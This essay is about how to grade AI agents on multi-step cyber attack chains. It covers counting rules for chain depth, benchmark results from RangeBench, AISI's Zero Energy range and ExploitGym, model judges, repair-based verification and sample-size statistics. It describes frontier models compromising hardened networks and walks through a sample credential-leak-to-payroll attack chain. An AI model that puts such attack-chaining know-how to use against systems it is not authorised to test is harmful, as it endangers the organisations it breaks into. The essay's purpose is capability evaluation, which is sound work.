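Two evaluators will agree on a count only if they count changes that both can observe. They could base a rule on Ammann and colleagues' minimal attack, in which removing any link breaks the rest, and on the list of capabilities that *RangeFactory* uses to decide which flaws can follow one another: running commands, reading files, writing files, sending traffic from a new network position, obtaining a credential, and logging in with one.

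1. Write down the starting point, the goal and the list of capabilities before any agent attempts the chain.
2. Count one link when an action gives the attacker a listed capability on a machine or account where they lacked it. If one action gives several capabilities, still count one.
3. Count nothing for scanning, for failed attempts, or for capabilities that come automatically with control of the same machine.
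4. Remove each link from the route in turn. If the rest still reaches the goal, leave that link out.
5. If several routes remain, use the one with the fewest links.

At Marlow Tiles, reading the error page gives the attacker a credential, which is one link. Logging in at the gateway gives them both authenticated access and a position inside the network, but it is one link because it is a single action. Opening the backup folder is the third link, because the folder is on another machine and opening it gives the attacker a capability they did not have on that machine. Evaluators might disagree about this link, since anyone inside the network can open the folder. The depth is therefore three. Dividing the search for the password into five smaller steps would not change the depth, because only the step that reveals the password gives the attacker anything on the list.

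Now suppose the gateway also asks for a code, which a second page leaks. The attack then has four links. The attacker can collect the password and the code in either order, so the longest sequence in which each link depends on the one before it is still three links long. The rule gives four because the formula has to include every link that must succeed.

The rule gives no credit for working out that the gateway accepts the leaked password, which may be the hardest part of discovering this chain. Depth measures how much an agent has to carry out but gives little indication of how hard it is to see that the links fit together.

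In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on deliberately vulnerable machines. They listed the subtasks in each chain before reviewing any transcripts, using at least two independent walkthroughs. This was a useful precaution, because evaluators who set the number of subtasks after seeing the runs may be tempted to divide the attack where their agent did well.

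### Where the formula fails

The formula can be checked directly on RangeBench, a set of test networks built with RangeFactory. Each network has three layers with one vulnerable machine per layer, and an agent must gain a foothold in one layer to reach the next. A single run therefore measures whether the agent succeeds at depths one, two and three of the same chain. The models in this comparison knew which services to attack and which publicly known flaws those services had.

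| Model | First machine | All three machines | Formula's prediction from the first | Average success per later link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 40.2% | 86.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 24.8% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 19.3% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 8.7% | 72.8% |

Success fell with depth, but all four models did better on the later links than on the first. Kimi-K3 reached the second machine in 64.2% of runs and passed the second and third links at almost the same rate, 87.0% and 86.8%.

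The pass rate per link can rise with depth even if agents do not improve as they go deeper, because runs in hard networks drop out early. Suppose an agent passes each link, at every depth, 95% of the time in half of the networks and 50% of the time in the other half. Its overall success rate is 72.5% at depth one, 57.6% at depth two and 49.1% at depth three. Of the runs that pass the first link, 79% pass the second, and of those, 85% pass the third.

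*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this point. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the curve of success against task length look as if the risk of failure falls during a task, even when that risk is constant or rising. Ord concluded in February 2026 that the risk does fall, reversing the earlier view, but such curves cannot establish this.

Zhao proposes running each task more than once. If the risk of failure is the same at every link, two runs of an eight-link chain should both succeed as often as one run of a comparable sixteen-link chain, because p⁸ × p⁸ = p¹⁶, where p is the chance of completing one link. If the longer chain succeeds less often than that, the risk rises with depth. Zhao applied this reasoning to software-task results from METR, a research non-profit, and found no evidence of falling risk. For five leading models in the older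 of two data releases, the risk appeared to rise. But the test assumes that repeated runs fail independently, and risk would also appear to rise if tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. Zhao recommends repeated runs on shorter and longer versions of the same task. RangeBench has the nested chains for this, but each model had only one run per network in its main comparison.

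*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which covers agents that make business decisions, also reports that risk rises during a task. It is weak support because its projections do not follow from the per-step reliability it reports. At 61% per step, an agent would complete eight steps about 2% of the time, but the paper projects 42%.

An agent can often retry a failed link. If one try works 60% of the time, three independent tries succeed 93.6% of the time (1 − 0.4³). Over eight links, this raises completion from under 2% to 59%. In practice, an agent tends to repeat its mistake, so retries help less than this. When RangeFactory's developers checked a sample of new networks, their agent had instructions for exploiting every flaw but still failed 77 attacks through its own errors. Another 100 turns recovered 14 of them, while a retry with a diagnosis of the failure recovered 31. Some retries also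 do harm, for example when wrong passwords lock the account.

**Alternative routes.** If Marlow had two leaking pages and an agent could find each password 70% of the time, independently of the other, the agent would find at least one 91% of the time, but the depth would still be three. If somebody accidentally exposed the backup folder to the Internet, the depth would fall to one, even though weaknesses A, B and C would all still be there. Evaluators who still called it a three-link chain would overstate what a successful agent had done.

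Suppose a ten-link chain has nine links that an agent completes 99% of the time and one that it completes 30% of the time. The agent completes the whole chain 27% of the time, but raising the average success rate per link, 92.1%, to the tenth power gives 44%. Adding another easy link would make the chain deeper but hardly any harder, while raising the agent's success rate on the difficult link could more than triple its completion rate for the chain.

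A mistake at one link may not show up until a later one. An agent at Marlow might copy the password correctly but record the wrong account name. The gateway then rejects the login, and the evaluator records a failure at the second link. A successful link can also leave the attacker in a poor position for the next one. RangeFactory's developers built 200 chains from flaws that their agents had already exploited separately, and checked that each flaw provided the capability the next one needed. Only 120 worked from end to end. A network rule might block a connection that an exploit relied on, or the captured machine might lack a necessary tool. Success at a link therefore depends partly on what came before it, which the formula rules out.

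Forgetting is another possible cause of late failure. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by giving two agent systems a record of what they had already explored. Neither system did better, and one took nearly three times as long to reason in each cycle. The autonomous system had not been losing its findings, so the record could do little to help it. The older system, in which a person typed the commands that Kimi K2.5 proposed, completed about half the subtasks on machines it never solved. In the stalled runs that Lovelace and colleagues reviewed, it usually had the evidence for a way forward but did not turn it into a plan. The study used only three targets, all with public walkthroughs, so it does not settle what limits agents on long chains. It does give a reason not to blame every late failure on the length of the attack.

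### Other measures of difficulty

Several alternatives to depth exist, and most would grade the Marlow network quite differently.

| Measure | Result at Marlow Tiles |
|---|---|
| Chain depth | 3 links |
| Fewest unknown flaws needed | 0 |
| Security boundaries crossed | 1, between the Internet and the internal network |
| Dead ends | At least 1, since the website rejects the leaked account |
| Expected attacker effort | Unknown until somebody estimates it for each link |
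| Human completion time | Unknown until an expert attempts the attack |

#### Unknown flaws

Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, wanted to compare how well networks would withstand flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Since nobody can say how likely such flaws are, they assumed that any service reachable over the network might have one, and counted how many an attacker would need. For an asset a, such as control of a particular machine:

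k(a) = the minimum of D(q) over all attack sequences q that reach a

D(q) is the number of distinct unknown flaws in the sequence. A flaw used on two machines counts once. Taking over a service and then the whole machine also counts once if nothing isolates the service from the rest of the machine.

In their first example, an outsider wants to control an internal machine that runs a remote-login service. A second machine, which outsiders can reach, runs the same login service and a website. An attacker with one unknown flaw in the login service can use it on the outer machine and then on the inner one, so k is 1. If the administrator blocks outsiders from the outer machine's login service, the attacker also needs a flaw in the website, and k rises to 2. Counting exploited machines would not show that the first arrangement is weaker, because the attacker has to take over two machines in both.

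The measure can also show risks that a list of flaws misses. In another example, the attacker needs two unknown flaws to control a server, so k is 2. Adding a backup server can leave k at 2, lower it to 1 or raise it to 3, depending on where the administrator puts the backup. When k rises to 3, the attacker needs to control both machines.

For grading AI agents, the main limitation of k is that it doesn't count weaknesses that are already known. Marlow scores zero, and so would a network with 30 links made entirely of public flaws, stolen passwords and careless permissions. The measure also treats a flaw in a small web form and one in a hardened firewall as equally hard to find. Wang and colleagues prove that calculating k exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large network. Checking whether k reaches a small fixed threshold is much easier. Albanese, Jajodia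 and colleagues, in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, add that the method assumes somebody already has the complete attack graph.

#### Effort, dead ends and boundaries

Other researchers have tried to estimate the attacker's effort directly. Wang and colleagues review proposals that use the effort along the easiest path, the average length of all paths, or the average time needed to compromise the network. The average length can mislead because it would rise from three to five if Marlow gained a second route with seven links, even though the attacker could still use the three-link route. A minimum-effort score avoids this problem but requires an estimate for every link, and a link that takes a person an afternoon may take an agent a minute.

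Evaluators can record an agent's effort after a run, but low effort does not always mean the chain was easy. On RangeBench, GPT-5.6-Luna made a median of 86 tool calls per run, compared with 138 for Kimi-K3, but it succeeded less than half as often, so it may have made fewer calls because it gave up sooner.

The number of dead ends measures how much there is to search. RangeFactory tested each chain with different numbers of harmless machines around it, bringing the total visible from about 7 to about 50. With depth fixed at three, Kimi-K3's success fell from 60.8% to 50.2% as machines were added, and its median number of tool calls rose from 104 to 177. The other models also lost about ten points, although the true effect could be zero under the paper's most cautious error estimate. The agents knew which services were vulnerable, so they had less reason to investigate the harmless machines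 than an uninformed attacker would.

Counting dead ends gives each one equal weight. An agent can dismiss forty machines quickly if a scan shows nothing of interest, but may spend its whole budget on one convincing false lead. Lovelace and colleagues' failure types include this kind of fixation, in which the agent keeps varying a tactic that does not work instead of changing its approach.

Security boundaries are easier to agree on, because a network diagram usually shows them. They include the edge of a network segment, a login and a sandbox. But crossing one may take anything from a stolen password to a series of memory primitives. Marlow's error page and backup folder cross no boundary, so counting boundaries leaves out two of the chain's three links.

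#### Human completion time

Measuring difficulty by how long a human would take avoids the counting problem. AISI estimates that The Last Ones takes a human expert about 20 hours, whether its evaluators count 32 steps or nine milestones. A *time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, that a model completes at a chosen success rate.

AISI calculates cyber time horizons at an 80% success rate. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning AISI would expect it to succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then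 did substantially better than the trend predicted, and in May AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

The horizons of those two models are hard to estimate because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It had only a few human timings for the six longest tasks. AISI limits how many tokens models can use partly because, without a limit, the leading models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

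More importantly for chains, AISI estimated the horizons from isolated tasks and left out its ranges because it had only two at the time. A 12-hour exercise on one program and a 12-hour attack across ten machines would get the same grade, although only the attack requires the agent to fit several links together.

Human time can also be a poor measure of difficulty for a machine. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a proposal for measuring the reliability of AI agents, records human time and the expected number of tool calls separately because a pilot study found large differences between them. Horizon length also depends on the chosen success rate. Under Ord's constant-risk model, the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it was only a quarter to a sixth as long. A mixture of easy and hard tasks at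 each length would widen the gap like this, so measuring tasks by human time does not remove the problem of unequal difficulty.

### A combined grade

The following scheme combines these measures and is not an established standard. It uses depth as the main scale and includes separate measures for what depth doesn't capture.

- **Success at each depth.** Evaluators apply the counting rule, run the same chain many times, and record how many runs complete each link. A run that gains the same capability by another route gets the same credit.
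- **Branching.** They record how many known ways lead through each link and how many plausible dead ends surround it.
- **Link difficulty.** They test the agent on each link from a checkpoint, and time an expert on the same link.
- **Conditions.** They state what the agent knew, how many retries it had and its token budget. The budget matters because, as AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found, performance on its two ranges kept rising with more computation and showed no plateau.

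The table shows how a report on 20 runs at Marlow Tiles might look. The numbers are invented, and the checkpoint rates and 20% completion rate come from the earlier example of a checkpoint design.

| Link | Runs that completed it | Continued from the previous link | Success from a checkpoint | Known ways through | Dead ends | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the password | 16 of 20 | 80% | 80% | 1 | 0 | 10 minutes |
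| 2. Pass the gateway | 5 of 20 | 31% | 70% | 1 | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 3. Read the payroll records | 4 of 20 | 80% | 90% | 1 | 0 | 10 minutes |

The agent fails most often at the gateway, the link that takes an expert the least time. It gets through more than twice as often when it starts there with the password already provided, so evaluators should look first at what it does with the password after finding it. The difference at the third link is based on only five runs and may be due to chance. If the evaluators had reported only that the agent completed a chain of depth three 20% of the time, the formula would have given a success rate of 58% for every link, and readers would not have seen the problem at the gateway.

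## Verifying attack chains that nobody planted

Evaluators can grade a chain by its depth only if they know the chain. When an agent fails on a planted path, they know that it missed a route that exists. If they build a network without planting any chains, they don't know the routes in advance, so they have to recognise a chain by its effect, such as the agent holding a secret it could only have obtained by breaking in. They also can't count the chains the agent missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

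Suppose an agent tests Marlow Tiles' real network and finds two working routes to the payroll records. The test result would look the same whether those were the only routes or two of twenty, and in the second case the company would still be exposed after closing both. A failed attempt is even harder to interpret, since the network might contain no route at all.

Evaluators could try to list the attack paths beforehand. *AEGIS* (2026) describes software that uses language models to find and validate attack paths for training exercises, including one with 46 machines. In a questionnaire, its paths scored comparably to human-written ones on measures such as engagement and believability. But a list of believable paths can still be incomplete, and software built on language models may miss the same paths as the agent under test.

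### Zero Energy

AISI built its earlier ranges from vulnerabilities arranged into attack chains, but it planted no chain in Zero Energy. It published the first Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*.

The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, based on another outlet's summary, that the review found no complete route to the goal.

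Help Net Security describes the network from AISI's technical report. The network has three Active Directory forests, one each for the corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's software for managing a company's accounts and machines, and a forest is a self-contained installation of it, so controlling one forest does not automatically give control of another. The company's administrators work from a dedicated machine, staff use a single sign-on system, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines.

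The agent starts on a machine connected to the network, with no account in any of the three forests. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research forest. To prove it has done so, the agent must supply the password hash of that forest's built-in administrator account. A password hash is a scrambled form of the password, and an intruder can use this kind to log in. AISI gave the agents the objective but no hints or Internet access.

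A program can therefore check the hash against the real one without any record of the route, because an agent that supplies the right hash must have obtained it somehow. The drawback is that the goal is narrow, so an agent that copied the company's research files without obtaining the hash would fail the test despite having done serious harm.

| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
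|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | no successful runs | no successful runs |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens.

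Many press reports, including one in The Jakarta Post, said the model solved the test in about five hours. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* explains below its headline that this was the fastest of 12 runs, at 5 hours and 18 minutes and a cost of about $50. The median was 15.4 hours, so at least six of the runs took that long or longer. An attacker who could run a dozen copies at once might care mostly about the fastest, but somebody running a single copy should expect a time closer to the median.

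AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. If it had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it could not have known whether the model had missed a route or the network was secure. The Astra runs showed that at least one route existed, so Sol had missed one. On a range without a planted path, the first successful run gives evaluators one known route, though there may be others.

Twelve successes in 12 runs leave some doubt about the success rate, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. More importantly, all the runs attacked the same network, so they are good evidence that the two models can reliably solve Zero Energy but much weaker evidence about how often the models would find a route through a different network.

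### Original research by the models

AISI reports that the Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services. They also combined clues from several systems, and wrote new tools or fixed broken ones. The work drew on network protocols, operating system internals, and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

This description is better evidence of discovery than the completion rate. Combining findings from different systems is close to recognising that the links of a chain fit together, which neither a count of flaws nor a correct hash can show. But the evidence is AISI's interpretation of what the agents did, and AISI compares it with behaviour on ranges that had planted weaknesses. An agent has little reason to invent a technique when it can reach its goal through a planted weakness, so the new range, as well as the new models, may explain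 some of the new behaviour.

OpenAI classifies both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability. A model can meet OpenAI's definition by devising and carrying out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy tests almost exactly this and that AISI considers the results to support the classification. The main uncertainty is how hardened the target was. Irregular, which also tested GPT-6 Astra, observed no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. Both findings can be right because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy was less hardened than AISI had planned.

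### The router error and other caveats

The misconfigured router let agents disguise their connections as internal ones and bypass the outer machines. AISI says the models therefore started from "assumed compromise", its term for a test in which the attacker is already inside, although they still had no login details. AISI's own review had missed the error, according to Diario TI.

It is hard to call this a shortcut when there is no intended route. An agent that works out how to disguise its connections has discovered a weakness the evaluators overlooked, and real networks contain mistakes of this kind. Under the counting rule for depth, gaining a new position in the network would even count as a link. The router error takes little away from the result as a test of whether the model can find a chain nobody planted.

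The error matters much more when the question is whether the model can break into a hardened network from outside. AISI meant the agent to overcome the outer machines first, and the error made that stage unnecessary. The error could also explain some of the consistency. If all 23 successful runs began with the same disguise, they represent only one discovery about how to get in. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same misconfigured network, its failures suggest that the rest of the attack was not easy even with the error.

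AISI plans to isolate the network more strongly and to test two starting positions, one outside it and one inside. That would show how much of the result depended on the router.

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, but not what a member of the public could get them to do. Disabling the safeguards doesn't weaken the evidence of discovery. No security team watched the network, so the results also don't show whether the models could evade detection.

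Two conditions affect the chain more directly. AISI turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in its simulation, including Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets from an intruder on the machine. Without it, the models may have been able to use stolen credentials in ways that a better-protected network would have blocked. The systems also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. A company with up-to-date patches might have closed a link that the models used.

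Zero Energy's small size could make the network easier or harder to attack. It has no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems, so an agent has fewer places to search than in a real company, but also fewer forgotten machines to exploit. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, suggested that the range may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He also warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

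AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' performance. That is reasonable for this network, but the models might do worse on the network AISI intended to build, with the router fixed and the protections on.

### ExploitGym and the wrong flaw

Agents can find their own routes even when evaluators assign them a flaw. ExploitGym, published in May 2026, contains 898 instances, each a real flaw in a working copy of the software. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs such as media and encryption software, 185 from the V8 JavaScript engine and 193 from the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To prove that its attack ran unauthorised code, the agent retrieves a secret flag.

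Wang and colleagues, who built ExploitGym, gave each agent one attempt of up to two hours per instance, with the standard defences switched off. An attempt counts as a success only if the agent captures the flag through the assigned flaw.

| Model | Captured the flag | Used the assigned flaw | Got there another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
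| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

These scores are no longer the best available. OpenAI has since reported 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview in May.

The choice of rule changes the measured gap between the leading models. Mythos Preview succeeded 31% more often than GPT-5.5 with the assigned flaw, but captured only 8% more flags. Wang and colleagues chose the stricter rule because software often contains easier flaws than the assigned one, and a fixed flaw allows a fair comparison between agents. The stricter rule also suits a defender who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is.

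The last column may be the most interesting for measuring discovery. Wang and colleagues read some of these attempts and found that the agent usually noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. More rarely, it decided that the assigned flaw could not be exploited and searched for another by reading the source code or running the program on many generated inputs. An agent that does this has found a link nobody gave it, but the attempt counts as a failure in the main score.

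The 69 and 90 are not all discoveries, though. The rule also excludes attempts that reproduce a known public exploit, and an agent may remember old flaws in old software. To count the discoveries, somebody would have to check each flaw against public records from before the model's training ended.

ExploitGym also lacks working exploits for some of its 898 instances, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Nobody knows how many instances a perfect agent could solve, so Mythos Preview's score of 17.5% does not mean that it missed 82.5% of the possible exploits.

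### Automatic checks and model judges

The flag in ExploitGym and the hash in Zero Energy are checked in much the same way. A program compares the agent's answer with the true value, so a convincing description of the work doesn't affect the verdict. Such a check can confirm that an attack worked, but not which route the agent took. Even ExploitBench's top-level check accepts an exploit of the wrong flaw.

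Wang and colleagues used language-model agents as judges to identify the route. Each judge received the complete record of the attempt, the files the tested agent had produced and the details of the assigned flaw, then decided whether the exploit used that flaw. For most of the tested models, two judges, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored every captured flag, and people settled the disagreements. The judges agreed on 294 of 313 cases (94%).

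The two judges could agree because they make the same mistakes, so two of the paper's authors labelled a sample by hand. They dropped one case that neither could decide, which left 58. The GPT-5.5 judge matched the human label in all 58 cases, and the Claude judge matched it in 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw.

Those two errors affect the leading score because only the Claude judge scored the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 experiments, which Anthropic helped run. In the sample, that judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two errors, but Mythos Preview would need to lose 37 successes to fall level with GPT-5.5.

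Zero Energy would be considerably harder to judge than ExploitGym, where the judge checks for one described flaw. On a range with no planted path, the judge would have to reconstruct the whole chain from a record of tens of millions of tokens, with nothing to compare the result against. It could also accept the agent's own explanation without checking it. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript, which suggests that AISI still wants people to do part of this job.

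Evaluators can use an automatic check to decide whether the attack worked, and a human or model judge to propose which weaknesses it used. They can then test the judge's proposal by experiment.

### Repairing one link at a time

The record of a successful attack usually contains many actions that contributed nothing. Ammann and colleagues define a minimal attack as one in which removing any step makes another step impossible. Evaluators could apply this definition to a working network by repairing only one weakness and rerunning the attack.

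After repairing a weakness, evaluators could rerun the attack in two ways. A *replay* repeats the agent's recorded actions on the repaired network, which shows whether that particular attack relied on the weakness. In a *fresh attempt*, the agent faces the repaired network without its earlier notes, which shows whether it can reach the goal some other way.

Suppose an agent at Marlow Tiles reads the payroll records and reports four weaknesses. Three are the leaking error page, the open gateway and the unprotected backup folder. The fourth is an outdated plug-in on the website, which the agent also exploited. Marlow has a second leaking page that nobody has noticed.

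| Weakness repaired | Replay | Fresh attempts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking error page | Fails | Some succeed, through the second page | A link in this chain, but another weakness can replace it |
| Open gateway | Fails | All fail | A link in this chain, with no replacement found |
| Backup folder | Fails | All fail | A link in this chain, with no replacement found |
| Outdated plug-in | Succeeds | Not needed | Not a link in this chain |

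The plug-in is a real flaw and Marlow should repair it, but it doesn't make the chain any deeper. The first row is more urgent for the company, because repairing the page it knows about would leave the payroll exposed.

Evaluators should first replay the attack several times with nothing repaired. If it works only half the time on the original network, one failure after a repair is weak evidence that the repair stopped it. They should also confirm that normal use still works after each repair, as VAST's automatic checks do for its prepared attacks. A repair that shuts down the gateway would stop the attack without showing that the attack depended on the repaired flaw.

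Repairing one weakness at a time can miss a link that has a backup. If the recorded attack tries one leaked password and then a second when the first fails, repairing either leak alone leaves the replay working, so both leaks would look unnecessary even though the attack needs one of them. Repairing weaknesses in pairs would reveal this, but with ten weaknesses there are 45 pairs to test.

Replays are cheap, but fresh attempts may be expensive. Testing ten weaknesses with five fresh attempts each would take 50 runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $8,400 and take about 770 hours in total, though they could run in parallel. The router would be the natural place to begin. If the Astra models still succeed from outside after AISI fixes the router error, they did not need that error to solve the range.

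The same method could replace some of the judging in ExploitGym, where a patch exists for the assigned flaw. If the agent's exploit still works on a patched copy, it did not need that flaw. If the exploit fails on the patched copy, that is weaker evidence that it used the flaw, because a patch can move code around in memory and break an exploit that uses a different flaw.

A repair test shows what an attack needed, but not whether the agent understood the attack. An agent that tried the leaked password on every machine would produce the same repair-test results as one that worked out where the password belonged. Evaluators could ask the agent, before any rerun, which single repairs would stop its attack. If it correctly names the gateway and leaves out the plug-in, that is some evidence that it understands how the steps depend on each other.

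### Estimating the chains that nobody found

Repairs help evaluators understand the chains an agent found, but they don't help count the ones it missed. Evaluators could estimate that number with a method ecologists use for animal populations. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one run finds six valid chains in a network and a second, independent run finds five, of which three are the same. The second run found three of the first run's six, or half. If it also found half of all the chains in the network, its five chains imply a total of ten:

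N = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m = (6 × 5) ÷ 3 = 10

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of chains found in each run, m is the number found in both, and N is the estimated total. Together the runs found eight different chains, so by this estimate two remain undiscovered.

With numbers this small, one shared chain more or less changes the estimate a lot. If the runs had shared two chains, the estimate would be 15, and with four it would be 7.5. If they had shared none, the formula would give no estimate.

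The method also assumes that every chain is equally easy to find, which is almost never true. Suppose a network has 20 chains, and each run has a 90% chance of finding each of the five easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 15 hard ones. On average, a run finds six chains, and two runs share 4.2. The formula would estimate a total of about 8.6 chains. The two runs would have found 7.8 different chains between them, so the evaluators would conclude that perhaps one was still undiscovered, when about 12 were.

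Two runs of the same model make this worse because they tend to share habits and blind spots. Using different models helps only if they fail in different ways. Telling the second agent to avoid the first agent's routes would cause the opposite error, because the runs would have fewer chains in common and the estimate would rise.

Evaluators also need a rule for when two chains are the same. If Marlow had two ways through each of its three links, there would be eight possible routes but only six weaknesses to repair, so it may be better to estimate the number of weaknesses than the number of chains. Evaluators must also check that every reported chain works. If two of the first run's six chains were false, removing them would lower the estimate from 10 to 6.7.

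The Zero Energy runs do not suit this method because the task ends at the first success, so each run gives at most one chain. If every run used the same route, the formula would give a total of one. To get an estimate, an evaluator would have to tell the agents to keep looking for chains after they reached the goal.

ExploitGym's results allow a rough test of the formula, using exploitable instances instead of chains. Mythos Preview solved 157 instances and GPT-5.5 solved 120, including 91 that both solved, so the estimated total is 157 × 120 ÷ 91, or about 207. This estimate was too low. Wang and colleagues found 239 solved instances when they combined the results of all seven models and added longer runs of up to six hours. GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% score would be about 381 instances if OpenAI tested it on all 898. The estimate was probably low because both models solved the easier instances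 and missed the harder ones. Evaluators should therefore treat the formula's result as a likely minimum.

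## Why chain scores are uncertain and hard to compare

ExploitGym tests a model on 898 instances, while AISI's results on The Last Ones usually come from ten runs on one network. Chain scores are therefore much less precise than scores for single flaws. They also depend on conditions that evaluators set differently: how much effort the agent may spend, what software helps it, whether it can find the answers, and whether anyone defends the network.

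### Ten runs on one network

Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10. Ten runs each are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better.

A 95% Wilson interval gives the completion rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For x successes in n runs, with r = x ÷ n and z = 1.96, its two ends are:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

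The interval runs from about 11% to 60% for 3 of 10, and from 31% to 83% for 6 of 10. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, so it is better to compare the results directly. Together, the two checkpoints succeeded in nine of 20 runs. If they were equally good, a split of those nine successes at least this uneven would occur by chance about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37).

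If two checkpoints had true success rates of 30% and 60%, evaluators would need about 42 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Mythos Preview's 157 successes on ExploitGym's 898 instances give a narrow interval of 15% to 20% for its success rate.

Cost is one reason samples are small. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) calculates that testing nine attack systems with ten models on its 40 simulated networks, five times each, could cost $270,000 and take 937 days.

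Their results also show why more runs on the same network would not be enough. With the Incalmo scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4 obtained a critical asset in all five attempts on 28 of the networks, in some but not all attempts on nine, and in none on three. An evaluator with only one of the 28 easy networks might record ten successes in ten runs, for an interval of 72% to 100%. That interval would describe performance on the chosen network well, but would not reflect the three networks where the agent always failed. One run on each of ten networks usually predicts performance on a new network better than ten runs on a single network.

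Evaluators must also decide how to treat runs that fail for technical reasons. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 ten times on Dante, a commercial training network with 27 flags. Eight runs ended with at most one flag because connections dropped or tools froze. The reported score of eight flags comes from the best run. Averaging all ten runs would mostly have measured how reliable the connection was, but reporting only the best run makes the model look more dependable than anyone has shown it to be.

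### How much effort the agent may spend

A model that stops at step 15 because it has run out of tokens gets the same score as one that could not have gone further with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues studied how much such limits matter. Their main experiment tested six models on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model attempted every task five times while being told whether each answer was correct, and five times without being told.

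The study allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per run and let the models submit answers repeatedly. When a model's working text passed 130,000 tokens, the older part was replaced with a summary. For cybersecurity, the study instead reused AISI data from a similar setup, with up to 50 million tokens on each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks and up to 100 million on The Last Ones.

The extra tokens helped much more on some benchmarks than on others.

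| Benchmark | Typical published limit, in tokens | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |

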